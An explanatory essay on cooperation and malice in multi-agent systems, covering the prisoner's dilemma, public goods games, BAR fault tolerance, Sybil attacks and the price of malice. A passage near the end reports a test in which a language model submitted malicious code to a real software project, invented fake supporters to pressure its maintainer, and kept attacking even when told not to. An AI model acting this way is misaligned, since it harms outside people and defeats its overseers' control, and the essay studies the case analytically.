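# Social dilemmas with malicious agents: cooperation, trust and false news in multi-agent systems

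## Why individual rewards can conflict with a shared goal

A social dilemma arises when each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all are worse off if none cooperates than if all do. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, company, robot or program. Overfishing is one example. Another is a news feed whose users would all like others to check stories before sharing them, but would each rather save the time themselves. Mathematicians began to study social dilemmas around 1950, and economists, biologists and philosophers followed. These dilemmas now matter to computer scientists too, because they build multi-agent systems, in which many programs act side by side and each may learn from its own reward.

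Most of the theory assumes selfish agents, which maximise their own reward and are indifferent to the reward of others. Real systems can also contain malicious agents, such as automated accounts (bots) that spread false news and whose operators want the group to fail. Selfishness alone does a good deal of harm, and game theory provides a way to measure it.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In mathematics, a game consists of players, the moves each can make, and a payoff to each player for every combination of moves. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of moves in which no player can gain by changing only its own move. An equilibrium need not be good for any of the players, and the prisoner's dilemma is the usual example.

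Police hold two suspects in separate cells. In the version in DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, each serves one year if both keep silent. If only one testifies, that one goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, each serves two years. Testifying takes a year off a prisoner's own sentence whatever the other does, from one year to none if the other keeps silent and from three years to two if the other testifies. Two prisoners who each reason correctly will therefore both testify and serve two years each, when they could have served one.

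Game theorists call silence cooperation and testifying defection. They write T (temptation) for the payoff of a lone defector, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection and S (sucker) for the payoff of a lone cooperator. A prisoner's dilemma is any such two-player game with T > R > P > S, for example 4, 3, 1 and 0. Each player does better by defecting, whether the other cooperates (T > R) or defects (P > S), but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate (R > P). Many authors add the condition 2R > T + S, so that two players can't do better than mutual cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

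In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) call the first of these motives greed and the second fear. Their definition of a social dilemma is somewhat wider than the prisoner's dilemma, since it requires only one of the two. In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation gives the highest reward, and a player defects only out of fear that its partner will. In Chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, and greed is the only reason to defect.

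According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025), a player needs to know only its own payoffs to conclude that it should defect. It doesn't need to know what the other player wants or whether the other player is rational. This matters for learning machines because they often start with no knowledge of one another.

Repeating the game can change how people play it. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who are usually credited with discovering the game, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in early 1950, and the pair did not always defect. John Nash, for whom the equilibrium is named, replied that this was not evidence about the single game, because a long series of rounds lets players reward and punish each other for earlier moves, an idea that most of the later remedies build on.

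### Four players and a common pot

Larger groups face the same problem in the public goods game. Each of four players gets one unit and either keeps it or puts it into a pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by 1.6 and pays a quarter of the result to each player, whether or not they contributed.

Each unit in the pot becomes 1.6 units, of which 0.4 returns to the contributor and 1.2 goes to the other three players. So each unit contributed leaves the contributor 0.6 units worse off but raises the group's total by 0.6.

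| Players who contribute | Each contributor ends with | Each withholder ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | – | 6.4 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| 0 | – | 1.0 | 4.0 |

If all four players contribute, each ends with 1.6. If none does, each ends with 1. If only one withholds, that player gets 2.2 and the other three get 1.2 each. However many others contribute, a player who switches from contributing to withholding gains 0.6 and the group as a whole loses 0.6, so the only Nash equilibrium is for nobody to contribute. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition for a group of any size, which is that the multiplier lies between 1 and the number of players. Below 1, contributing reduces the group's total. Above the number of players, contributors get back more than they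 put in, so there is no dilemma.

Real players start well above the selfish prediction in the bottom row and drift towards it. Arechar, Gächter and Molleman (2017), in *Conducting interactive experiments online*, ran this game with 20 points per player for ten rounds, with 18 groups in university laboratories and 62 groups recruited online. Between the first and tenth rounds, average contributions fell from 11.04 points to 4.63 in the laboratory and from 15.00 to 7.85 online.

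In *Worst-case Equilibria*, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009) measure the harm from selfishness by the ratio between the worst Nash equilibrium and the best outcome that a central authority could arrange. They call this ratio the price of anarchy, and first put the idea forward in 1999. Applying it requires a measure of how well the whole system does, usually social welfare, the total reward of the agents that the system should serve. In the four-player game, the only equilibrium yields 4 and the optimum yields 6.4, so the ratio is 0.625 (some authors invert it and write 1.6). Selfishness therefore destroys three eighths of the welfare the group could have had.

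The size of the loss depends heavily on the setting. According to *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025), drivers who each pick their own quickest route can make total travel time up to 33% worse than the optimum when delay on each road grows linearly with traffic. The survey *Computer Science and Game Theory* notes that without such a restriction, the loss has no upper limit. The price of anarchy also describes only equilibria, which real agents may not reach. The 2025 paper cites simulations in which self-interested drivers who learn did significantly better than perfectly rational ones would have. The price of anarchy is therefore a worst case for selfish agents, and its definition does not cover agents that try to lower everyone else's reward.

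### Agents that learn from reward

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, break it down into a policy, which is the agent's rule for choosing an action from what it has observed; a reward, which follows each action; a value function, which estimates the reward still to come; and the environment in which all this happens. In Q-learning, one of the standard methods, the agent keeps a table with a value Q for every action in every situation. Most of the time it takes the action with the highest value, and now and then it tries one at random. After each action it corrects the entry:

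new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how much new experience overrides old experience. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight future rewards get, so an agent with γ near 0 acts mostly for immediate reward.

The public goods game shows what happens when several agents apply this rule at once. Suppose that the other three players each contribute half of the time, at random, and that the learner looks only at immediate reward. Their contributions bring it 0.6 on average, so it ends with 1.0 if it contributes too and 1.6 if it withholds. After enough rounds, its table holds roughly those two values and it withholds. If the other three learn in the same way, they also stop contributing, and the entries fall to 0.4 and 1.0. All the learners are now poorer, but they keep withholding because it still earns each of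 them 0.6 more than contributing would.

In most real dilemmas, people cooperate or defect through many small actions over time rather than a single choice between paying and keeping, and they can do either well or badly. Researchers represent this with Markov games, in which the world can be in any of a set of states. The current state and the players' moves together determine, with fixed probabilities, the next state and each player's reward. Players may see only part of the state. The prisoner's dilemma is a special case with only one state.

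In 2017, Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind used Markov games to define the sequential social dilemma. They measure some aspect of behaviour, such as aggression, and use a threshold to sort policies into a cooperative set and a defecting set. They then let policies from the two sets play each other and record the average long-run rewards as four numbers, R, P, S and T. The Markov game is a sequential social dilemma if these numbers satisfy the usual inequalities. On this definition, cooperation is a learned course of behaviour, not a property of a single action such as a step forward or a turn to the left.

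One of the two small games used to test the idea is Gathering, in which two players walk around a grid and collect apples. Each apple is worth one point and grows back after a delay. Players can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. Hitting the rival earns no points, so the only benefit is time alone with the apples. Each player learned separately with a deep Q-network, a neural network that replaces the table when there are too many situations to list. After 40 million steps, players fired often where apples were scarce and removed rivals stayed out for a long time, but mostly left each other alone where apples were plentiful.

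When the researchers matched peaceful policies against aggressive ones, most of the settings that qualified as dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. The reward for mutual aggression (P) exceeds the reward for being peaceful against an aggressive player (S) because two aggressive players keep knocking each other out, so each gets some time alone with the apples. A peaceful player facing an aggressive one never gets that time.

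In the game Wolfpack, cooperating is harder to learn than hunting alone. Two wolves chase a prey, and when one touches it, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward that grows with the number of wolves there. Larger group rewards and larger radii led to more joint captures. Some wolves cooperated by meeting first and then hunting together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

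Gathering and Wolfpack can both yield the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, but larger neural networks made players more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to which behaviour is harder to learn. In Gathering, aiming a beam at a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, while in Wolfpack, coordinating a hunt takes more skill than hunting alone. A payoff table doesn't show these differences in difficulty. More capable learners are better at the more complicated behaviour, which may be the harmful one.

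### Why separate learners drift towards defection

In these experiments, each agent treated the other as part of the environment. Such an agent can detect that its environment has become hostile, but it cannot represent that its own defections taught the other agent to defect. Similar results have accumulated since 2017, and *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) states that independent deep reinforcement learners fail to cooperate in sequential social dilemmas.

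Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, analyze how individual rewards can conflict with a shared goal in repeated games. In their game, a player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player a larger benefit b. Each agent cooperates with probability p after the other has cooperated and with probability q after the other has defected. The difference r = p − q measures how strongly the agent reciprocates. When an agent cooperates a little more often, it loses c for each extra act, but each act also raises the chance that the other player cooperates by r, which returns an expected benefit of b × r. The agent therefore gains from cooperating more only if r is greater than c/b.

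When the benefit of cooperation is twice its cost, selfish learners become more cooperative only if the other players' degree of reciprocity is above one half. In a population that starts with random habits, the average degree of reciprocity is zero, so selfish learners begin by becoming less cooperative and, above all, less forgiving. In simulations with 2,500 agents that all learned at the same rate, the population ended in unconditional defection with payoffs near zero.

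When Wolfe and Plotkin let the learning rates vary, the population settled on generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that always returns cooperation and forgives a defection about half of the time. Slow learners kept much of their early reciprocity while fast learners changed, so when forgiveness had vanished everywhere, enough reciprocity remained to make cooperation profitable again. The model is simple, since agents adjust two numbers and know exactly which direction improves their payoff, but it shows that selfish learning need not end in defection.

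Other work suggests that patience helps learners cooperate. In the simulations that Zheng and colleagues review, pairs of Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate when they give weight both to past experience and to the long term, and mostly defect when they discard experience or consider only the present. Geng and colleagues derive thresholds for how much future reward must count. For example, the strategy "win-stay, lose-shift", which cooperates after both players made the same move and defects after they made different ones, is stable among learners if the discount factor γ exceeds c/(b − c), where c is the cost of cooperating and b is the benefit. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, γ must exceed 0.5.

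In both Gathering and Wolfpack, however, agents that valued the future more defected more readily. In Gathering, this is probably because firing the beam takes time now but yields apples later. Patience supports cooperation when a defector can expect retaliation, but it supports attacking when the victim is out of the game.

### The usual remedies

The oldest remedy is reciprocity, in which players who meet repeatedly make their cooperation depend on what the others did. The Folk Theorem, a group of results about repeated games, shows that long repetition can sustain almost any payoff as an equilibrium, as long as no player gets less than it could secure alone. These equilibria include cooperation but also many worse outcomes, and the theorem does not determine which one will occur.

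Reputation extends reciprocity to strangers. In one model that Geng and colleagues analyse, agents cooperate with partners of good standing and defect against the rest, and they see a partner's standing with probability q (not the q used above). This policy is stable if γ × q exceeds c/b, so poor information undermines cooperation just as impatience does. A related method lets agents choose their partners, which leaves defectors with nobody to exploit.

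Punishment directly reduces the punished player's payoff. After ten rounds without punishment, Arechar and colleagues changed the rules to let players give up one point to take three from another player. Average contributions rose at once, from 4.63 to 12.94 in the laboratory and from 7.85 to 16.15 online, and stayed high. Most of the punishment fell on people who had contributed less than the punisher, though a few players punished generous contributors.

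Designers of artificial agents can also change the reward itself. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) lowered learning agents' rewards when outcomes were unequal. Many later methods likewise add a term for how well the other agents are doing. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* objects that these methods are hard to apply in practice because an agent must be able to read the others' rewards, which it rarely can outside a simulation.

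In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) avoid this by having an agent predict how its partner will respond to each of its possible actions. The agent switches between a cooperative policy and a hostile one. One such agent led standard learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have ended up defecting. The method is close to opponent shaping, where an agent chooses actions for their effect on what others will learn.

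All these remedies assume that the other agents respond to reward. The standard learner in that last experiment cooperates because the hostile policy lowers its reward, and a three-point fine deters only a player that cares about losing points. The assumption holds by construction for selfish learners, but only in part for language models. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had three models from 2024 play repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. They found that cooperation varied with the incentives and gave way to defection as the known last round approached, but that the language of the instructions, English or Vietnamese, sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model.

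In the four-player game, suppose the three contributors respond to a withholder by keeping their own units in the next round. The withholder's payoff drops from 2.2 to 1, which a selfish agent would want to avoid. But the contributors' payoffs also drop, from 1.2 to 1, so their retaliation helps a withholder whose objective is to make them poorer.

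## What makes an agent malicious rather than selfish or faulty

A malicious agent has an objective that is served by harming other agents or the shared goal, even if doing so leaves it worse off. The definition depends on the agent's objective rather than the amount of damage it does, so a malicious agent may fail to do any damage while a selfish one can do a great deal.

### A player who pays to do harm

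In the four-player game with a multiplier of 1.6, a selfish player and a malicious player may both withhold their contributions. The selfish player does it to gain 0.6, while the malicious player does it because each of the other three loses 0.4, and its own gain is incidental. An observer who sees only one round's contributions can't tell the two players apart.

In an extended version of the game, after the organiser pays out the pot, a player may pay 0.1 to destroy 0.3 of every other player's payoff. The table shows the fourth player's options when the other three contribute and never use this move. The last row shows a more expensive version of the move.

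| Fourth player's choice | It ends with | Each of the others ends with | Its lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Withhold | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Withhold, pay 0.1 to destroy | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Withhold, pay 0.4 to destroy | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

An agent is malicious if it still does harm when this leaves it worse off. A malicious player gives up the 0.1 to do harm, while a selfish player only withholds cooperation, because giving up the 0.1 would leave it with less.

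The test can use the game's ordinary choice between contributing and withholding. If the multiplier rises to 4.8, each unit contributed returns 1.2 to the contributor, so a selfish player contributes. A player who still withholds gives up 0.2 per unit to deny each of the others 1.2.

A spiteful player harms others to get ahead of them. It will give up 0.1 of its own payoff to do so if its lead grows from 1.0 to 1.2, but it won't give up 0.4 if that cuts its lead to 0.9. A malicious player who cares only about the others' losses will give up either amount. This difference doesn't sharply separate the two motives, because a malicious player with some interest in its own payoff might also refuse to give up 0.4. A more reliable difference is that spite depends on comparing oneself with others, while someone who wants a news feed to fail is usually not competing with its readers.

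This test must count only losses that the agent does not expect to recover. In the experiments by Arechar and colleagues, most of the players who spent a point to punish someone could hope to get it back through higher contributions. The few who punished generous contributors are more likely to have been malicious, though we can't tell their motive from their spending alone.

An agent's own loss also doesn't distinguish malice from malfunction, since a program with a bug might lose 0.1 in every round without benefiting anyone. Faults can harm others too, and this requires no intent. *Leveraging Altruism in Cooperative Services* (Martin, 2007) describes a case from the early internet in which a misconfigured router announced that it was the best path to most of the network and disrupted global connectivity for over two hours.

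Changing the circumstances can reveal the difference. If the organiser removes the destructive move, a malicious player looks for another way to do harm, while the buggy program has no harmful goal to pursue. A player who believed that giving up 0.1 gave the others a bonus will stop on seeing the true figures. Inferring an objective from behaviour alone is harder, because a malicious agent can behave well for as long as that suits it.

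### The BAR model

People who build computer networks face all of these agents at once and often can't find out which is which. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, proposed a way to design for the mixture. Their setting is a service that members run for one another with nobody in charge, such as students who keep backup copies of each other's files. Each member's computer is a node, and a protocol lays down which messages it should send and when. The model has three classes of node:

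- Byzantine nodes may deviate from the protocol in any way and for any reason. They may be broken, misconfigured or hijacked, or they may pursue an objective unknown to the designers, such as harm to the service or its users.
- Altruistic nodes follow the protocol exactly, even where deviating would pay.
- Rational nodes deviate if and only if deviating increases their net benefit, as measured by a utility function that the designers know. They are selfish agents in the sense used so far.

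Malicious agents are deliberately put in the same class as broken machines, because a guarantee that holds for any behavior by a node does not depend on why the node behaves that way.

In the older theory of Byzantine fault tolerance, nodes were either correct or faulty, and the number of faulty ones had to stay below a limit. Such a limit isn't credible where every member stands to gain by deviating. On the file-sharing network Gnutella, according to Martin, 66% of users shared no files at all. The problem becomes unsolvable if designers count all such users as Byzantine, but if they assume that everyone is rational, one misconfigured machine can bring the service down.

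In the model, rational nodes also follow the protocol when deviating would gain them nothing. They are cautious, so each one assumes that there are as many Byzantine nodes as possible and that they all act in the way that hurts it most. They don't collude, and nodes that do count as Byzantine, even if their motive is profit.

A protocol can guarantee safety and liveness to the altruistic and rational nodes in two ways. Safety means that certain bad things never happen, and liveness means that the service keeps getting its work done. An incentive-compatible Byzantine fault-tolerant protocol guarantees both and also ensures that every rational node does best by following it exactly. A BAR-tolerant protocol allows rational nodes to deviate from it, but safety and liveness must still hold under any deviation that benefits those nodes. Every incentive-compatible Byzantine fault-tolerant protocol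 is also BAR-tolerant.

Martin uses the looser standard. In his protocol, idle altruistic nodes take over work from busy ones. Rational nodes can avoid the extra work by pretending to be busy, and the guarantees hold even if every node does so. He judges the result by the social welfare of the non-Byzantine nodes.

### How many Byzantine nodes a service can survive

Aiyer and colleagues assume that at most (n − 2)/3 of the n nodes are Byzantine, so a service needs at least 3f + 2 nodes to tolerate f Byzantine ones. For example, a service with 11 nodes can tolerate three.

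The limit of about a third comes from the need for overlapping majorities. The nodes have to agree on a sequence of decisions without waiting for everybody, because the three Byzantine nodes might never answer. The node that made a proposal sits out the steps that settle it, which leaves ten, and a decision needs seven of those ten. Any two groups of seven share at least four members. At most three of those four can be Byzantine, so at least one is not, and that node will not back two contradictory decisions. Conventional Byzantine protocols need only 3f + 1 nodes. The extra node is needed because a slow proposer has an interest in the outcome of its own proposal and might obstruct the others to get the result it prefers.

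Within that limit, the service uses several sanctions to deter rational nodes from misbehaving. The most severe requires a proof of misbehaviour, a set of signed messages that shows a node broke the rules without relying on witnesses. A node that agrees to store a piece of a file signs a receipt containing a hash, a short code computed from the data. When the owner asks for the piece back, the node may return it, show that the 30-day lease has run out, or show that the owner has since replaced it. A node that has just crashed also gets a grace period. If the node instead signs a reply with the wrong data, the receipt and the reply together prove that it misbehaved, and all the other nodes evict it.

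A node that doesn't answer leaves no such evidence, and another node's complaint about it may be false. The backup service therefore lets requests pass through a witness, a role the nodes perform jointly by all keeping the same record. If no answer arrives in time, the nodes together certify the failure, and the certificate serves as proof.

Smaller lapses need faster remedies, such as denial of service, which here means refusing to deal with a node rather than flooding it with traffic. If a node doesn't receive a message it is due, it ignores all other messages from the node that should have sent it, and sends that node nothing, until the missing message arrives. A rational node therefore takes a risk if it skips even one recipient. When its turn comes to make a proposal, that recipient and the Byzantine nodes could all stay silent, leaving it without enough replies.

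Penance deals with bad timing. Some steps let a node declare that another has been too slow, and nobody can disprove the declaration. So each node keeps a list of those whose declarations come suspiciously early or late, and publishes it when its turn to propose comes. Listed nodes must then send an extra message, long enough to use more resources than they could expect to save by the bad timing. The node that published the list doesn't have to receive these messages, so it loses nothing by reporting honestly.

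Refusing service and imposing penance deter nodes that care about being penalized, but a malicious node may not care. Against malicious nodes, the service relies mainly on redundancy. An owner splits each file into coded pieces stored on different nodes and can rebuild it even if f of them fail. Nodes also take turns proposing, which limits the damage from a node that works as slowly as it can without triggering a timeout. In tests, the prototype backed up 100 megabytes to ten nodes in under four minutes, and the data remained recoverable if three of them failed.

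### Why identities have to be expensive

The scheme depends on counting nodes, and an attacker can corrupt the count by posing as many members at once, which is called a Sybil attack. Aiyer and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a trusted authority decides who may join and ties each member to one cryptographic key, so the scheme is not designed for networks that anyone can join. They had in mind 30 co-workers who could get their keys from a volunteer, 500 students in a dormitory who could get theirs from the university, and 50 non-profit organisations that could get theirs from the supplier of their donated computers.

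In the model, expensive identities make it reasonable to assume a limit on the number of Byzantine nodes. They also give rational nodes a future in the system that they could lose, and they connect a node to a person who can be fined or disgraced outside the system.

These guarantees fail where accounts are easy to create. Suppose one person adds fake accounts to a network with 100 honest ones. Each fake account raises both the total n and the number of Byzantine nodes. The bound holds up to 49 fakes, which are just under a third of the 149 accounts, and fails at 50, which are exactly a third of 150.

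Sanctions can then punish honest members. In the backup service, nodes cut off any member that f + 1 different nodes have reported as faulty, since f liars can't reach that number alone. With 11 nodes, f is three, so an operator who controls four can get an honest member excluded. Eviction is also a weaker penalty, because an evicted operator can just open another account. Even in their closed system, Aiyer and colleagues limited the new identities a member could get after disk crashes, for example to three at the start and one more every two years, and made each new identity take over the old one's duties.

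Reputation has the same weakness. Cooperating only with agents in good standing does little against an agent that can escape a bad reputation by taking a new identity, unless newcomers start with little trust. Honest newcomers are then distrusted too.

### Hard cases

A troll who is paid for each inflammatory post can do harm out of self-interest. In the public goods game, suppose an outsider gives a player 0.2 each time it uses the move that lowers its own payoff by 0.1 and every other player's by 0.3. A selfish player now gains 0.1 by doing harm. It would stop if the payments stopped, so the troll is selfish and the outsider is malicious. A fine of more than 0.1 would deter the player, but only until the outsider raised the payment enough to offset it. In the BAR model, the troll counts as Byzantine because it colludes and because its income comes from a source that the designers left out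 of the utility function.

Whether a bot with a malicious owner is itself malicious depends on the bot's objective. A script that posts from a list has no objective of its own, so it makes sense to judge the owner and the script together. The owner also bears the costs, and meets the test for malice by replacing banned accounts at a loss. A learning bot whose reward rises when others do badly has a malicious objective itself, and would keep pursuing it if the owner lost interest and left it running. A bot that learns only to maximise shares falls between these two cases. It is selfish, and does harm because its owner chose a reward that false stories happen to earn.

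Someone who believes a false story and passes it on to warn friends is not malicious, because their objective is to help and good evidence would, at least in principle, change their behaviour. The cost test alone would give the wrong answer here, since the believer may give up time and standing to share the story. The story can still harm readers as much as if a bot had posted it. A protocol that must survive false reports can treat both the believer and the bot as Byzantine, but a platform deciding how to respond can't treat them alike, because a correction may work on the believer and will not work on the bot's owner.

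The last case is an agent that harms others as a means of completing its task. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well language models carry out cyberattacks by having them try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The testers had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the safeguards against misuse. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs.

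Using fake supporters is a small-scale Sybil attack, and the episode must have looked malicious to the maintainer, but AISI concluded that the model acted this way to complete its task. In some runs, a faulty prompt had suggested that no legitimate solution existed, though the model sometimes behaved the same way when it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

The model often stated in its reasoning that the maintainer was part of the exercise, which could be a defence of its attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this defence by replaying the run in simulation from just before the attack. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With 16 such edits, the model still attacked in every replay, although when asked directly it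 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 replays.

So sincere error is not a sufficient explanation, and malice isn't a good one either. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 60% of runs, and when it held back, it mainly cited practical obstacles. Järviniemi and colleagues think the likeliest motive is a drive to finish assigned tasks, but they call this difficult to analyse, and much of their evidence consists of the model's own reasoning and answers. In these experiments, attacking was always a possible way to make progress. The decisive case would be one where attacking left the model worse off and brought it no closer to its goal.

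On this evidence, the model fits the definition of a selfish agent, because its reward is task success and it gives little weight to anyone else's interests. If it causes harm only as a means to that success, blocking the harmful method or making the legitimate one workable should reduce the harm. A malicious agent would respond to the block by looking for another way to cause harm.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

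Real attackers have particular goals and limited money, time and skill, so it can seem wasteful to prepare for agents that might do anything. Martin argues that tolerating Byzantine behaviour takes a lot of resources and is sometimes impossible, and that a designer who can assume more about why nodes deviate can solve problems that are otherwise out of reach. This supports treating selfish agents as selfish rather than Byzantine. One could extend this reasoning to malicious agents and build defences around what known attackers are trying to achieve.

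Aiyer and colleagues reject this approach. They argue that nodes can develop arbitrarily subtle tactics, so experiments showing that a protocol withstands the attacks its creator thought of are not enough. The designer has to prove that the protocol meets its goals against every strategy the model allows. Suppose a platform removes any account that posts more than 100 times a day. An operator who was sending 1,000 posts a day from one account can pursue the same aim by sending 100 from each of ten accounts, without breaking the rule.

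The objection is more convincing about budgets than about tactics, and the BAR model already accounts for budgets through f, the assumed limit on how many nodes an attacker can control. In the network with 100 honest accounts, breaking the bound takes 50 fakes, which costs $50 if an account costs $1 and $50,000 if it costs $1,000. A designer can choose f based on what is known about attackers' means without assuming anything about what they will do with the accounts. The reliability of the proof then depends on how accurate the estimate of f is.

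The July incident supports the reply. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough, and it had no real-time monitoring of the test. AISI credits ordinary precautions with limiting the damage. A reviewer rejected the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. Neither precaution required anyone to foresee that a language model would invent supporters for its own code. But AISI also warns that the margin was narrow in several cases because it depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

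## How much damage malicious agents do to selfish ones

The price of anarchy measures how much a group loses because its members are selfish. *When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) defines the price of malice as how much more the group loses when a few members are malicious, and works it out for a network of computers whose owners can each buy protection against a virus.

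### A virus on a network

Each of n nodes decides whether to inoculate itself by installing anti-virus software, which costs 1. A virus then starts at a random node and spreads to every node it can reach without passing through an inoculated one. A node that catches it loses L. The expected cost to a node is

cost = a + (1 − a) × L × k / n

where a is 1 if the node inoculates and 0 if it doesn't, and k is the size of its cluster, meaning all the unprotected nodes connected to it, itself included. The virus hits the node if it starts anywhere in that cluster, which has probability k/n.

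Going without protection costs a node more than 1 if its cluster has more than n/L members. So in a Nash equilibrium no cluster is larger than n/L, and any inoculated node that dropped its protection would be in a cluster of at least that size. Protection is partly a public good, because an inoculated node also shields its neighbours, who pay nothing for it.

In a row of eight nodes with L = 3, if only nodes 3 and 6 inoculate, the other six form three clusters of two, and each of those six nodes has an expected loss of 3 × 2/8 = 0.75. Inoculating counts as a loss of 1, so the total is 2 + 6 × 0.75 = 6.5. This is an equilibrium because an unprotected node's expected loss would rise from 0.75 to 1 if it inoculated, and node 3's or 6's would rise from 1 to 1.875 if it stopped inoculating.

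If node 3 is malicious and only pretends to be inoculated, nodes 1 to 5 form a single cluster, and the four selfish nodes in it each have a cost of 3 × 5/8 = 1.875. The cost is still 1 for node 6 and 0.75 each for nodes 7 and 8. The total for the seven selfish nodes is therefore 10, up from 5.5 when node 3 was honest. Moscibroda and colleagues leave the malicious node's own cost out of the sum because otherwise it could raise the total just by harming itself.

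In the second case, the selfish nodes have no reason to change anything because they believe that node 3 is inoculated. To handle this, Moscibroda and colleagues separate a player's perceived cost from its actual cost. In a Byzantine Nash equilibrium, no selfish player can lower its perceived cost by changing its own choice. They then add up the actual costs to calculate the damage.

The price of malice for b malicious players is one ratio divided by another. The first ratio is the cost of the worst Byzantine Nash equilibrium divided by the cost of the best outcome that full cooperation could achieve. The second is the price of anarchy, which is the same ratio with no malicious players. A price of malice above 1 means that malice does harm. On the eight-node path, nodes 1, 4, 5 and 8 could inoculate instead, which is also stable and costs 7. The equilibrium that costs 6.5 is therefore not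 the worst one, so dividing 10 by 6.5 does not give the price of malice. The definition also takes the worst case over every network of the kind under study, not just this path.

### What a few liars do to a grid

Moscibroda and colleagues proved their bounds for rectangular grids, in which each node has up to four neighbors. A planner would inoculate whole rows and columns to divide the grid into small squares. With s selfish nodes, the total cost is then s^(2/3) × L^(1/3), up to a constant factor. The worst selfish equilibrium has a total cost of about s, so the price of anarchy grows as the cube root of s/L.

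How much malicious players add to the social cost depends on what the selfish players know. In the oblivious model, selfish players don't suspect that anyone is malicious. If the number of malicious players, b, is below L/2 − 1, the worst equilibrium has a social cost of about s + b²n/L, and the price of malice is about 1 + b²/L + b³/(sL). For larger b, the price of malice is about L.

The square comes from how liars join clusters. Suppose every second column inoculates, leaving the unprotected columns between them as separate clusters of n/L nodes. One liar in an inoculated column connects the clusters on either side, and b liars in successive columns connect b + 1 clusters. The virus is then about b + 1 times as likely to start in the joined cluster as in a single column, and it infects about b + 1 times as many nodes when it does.

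In a 100-by-100 grid with L = 100, this arrangement costs 10,000 when everyone is honest. Ten liars raise the cost to about 21,100, and 49 liars (half a percent of the nodes) raise it to about 257,000. The formula assumes that the liars pick their positions well and that nobody notices them.

Malicious players can also prevent a system from settling. Suppose node 3 in the row of eight announces that it has dropped its protection. Nodes 2 and 4 inoculate in response. When node 3 announces that it is inoculated again, nodes 2 and 4 drop their protection because it is no longer worth the money, and the cycle can repeat. Moscibroda and colleagues show that two malicious players are enough to keep any network in this game from settling. One is enough on some networks, but not on those where every node is connected to every other.

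They also point out that taxes and payments can lower a high price of anarchy but don't work on malicious players, so often the only option is to keep those players out or limit their number.

### When fear makes selfish players cooperate

In the second model, selfish players know that b of the nodes are malicious but not which ones. They are extremely risk-averse, so each acts to minimise the highest cost it could face.

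With one malicious node in the row of eight, the old arrangement is no longer stable. Node 3 might be lying, which would give node 1 an expected loss of 1.875, so node 1 inoculates and accepts a loss of 1 instead. One stable arrangement has nodes 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8 inoculating. Each unprotected node is then in a cluster of at most two even if a neighbour is lying, so its expected loss is at most 0.75.

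| Situation on the row of eight | Nodes that claim to be inoculated | Selfish nodes | Their total cost | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is malicious or suspects malice | 3, 6 | 8 | 6.5 | 0.81 |
| Node 3 is lying and nobody suspects it | 3, 6 | 7 | 10 | 1.43 |
| Everyone fears one liar, but there is none | 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 | 8 | 6.125 | 0.77 |
| Everyone fears one liar, and one of the five is lying | 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 | 7 | 5.5 | 0.79 |

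Fear alone lowers the average cost here, whether or not a liar exists. Selfish players inoculate too little because they ignore the benefit to their neighbours, and fear makes them inoculate more. The plan with the lowest cost for all eight players would inoculate four nodes. The unsuspecting players inoculated two and the fearful ones five. Fear can also make too many players inoculate. In another equally stable outcome, everyone except nodes 3 and 6 inoculates, and if there is no liar, the cost is 6.75, compared with 6.5 without fear.

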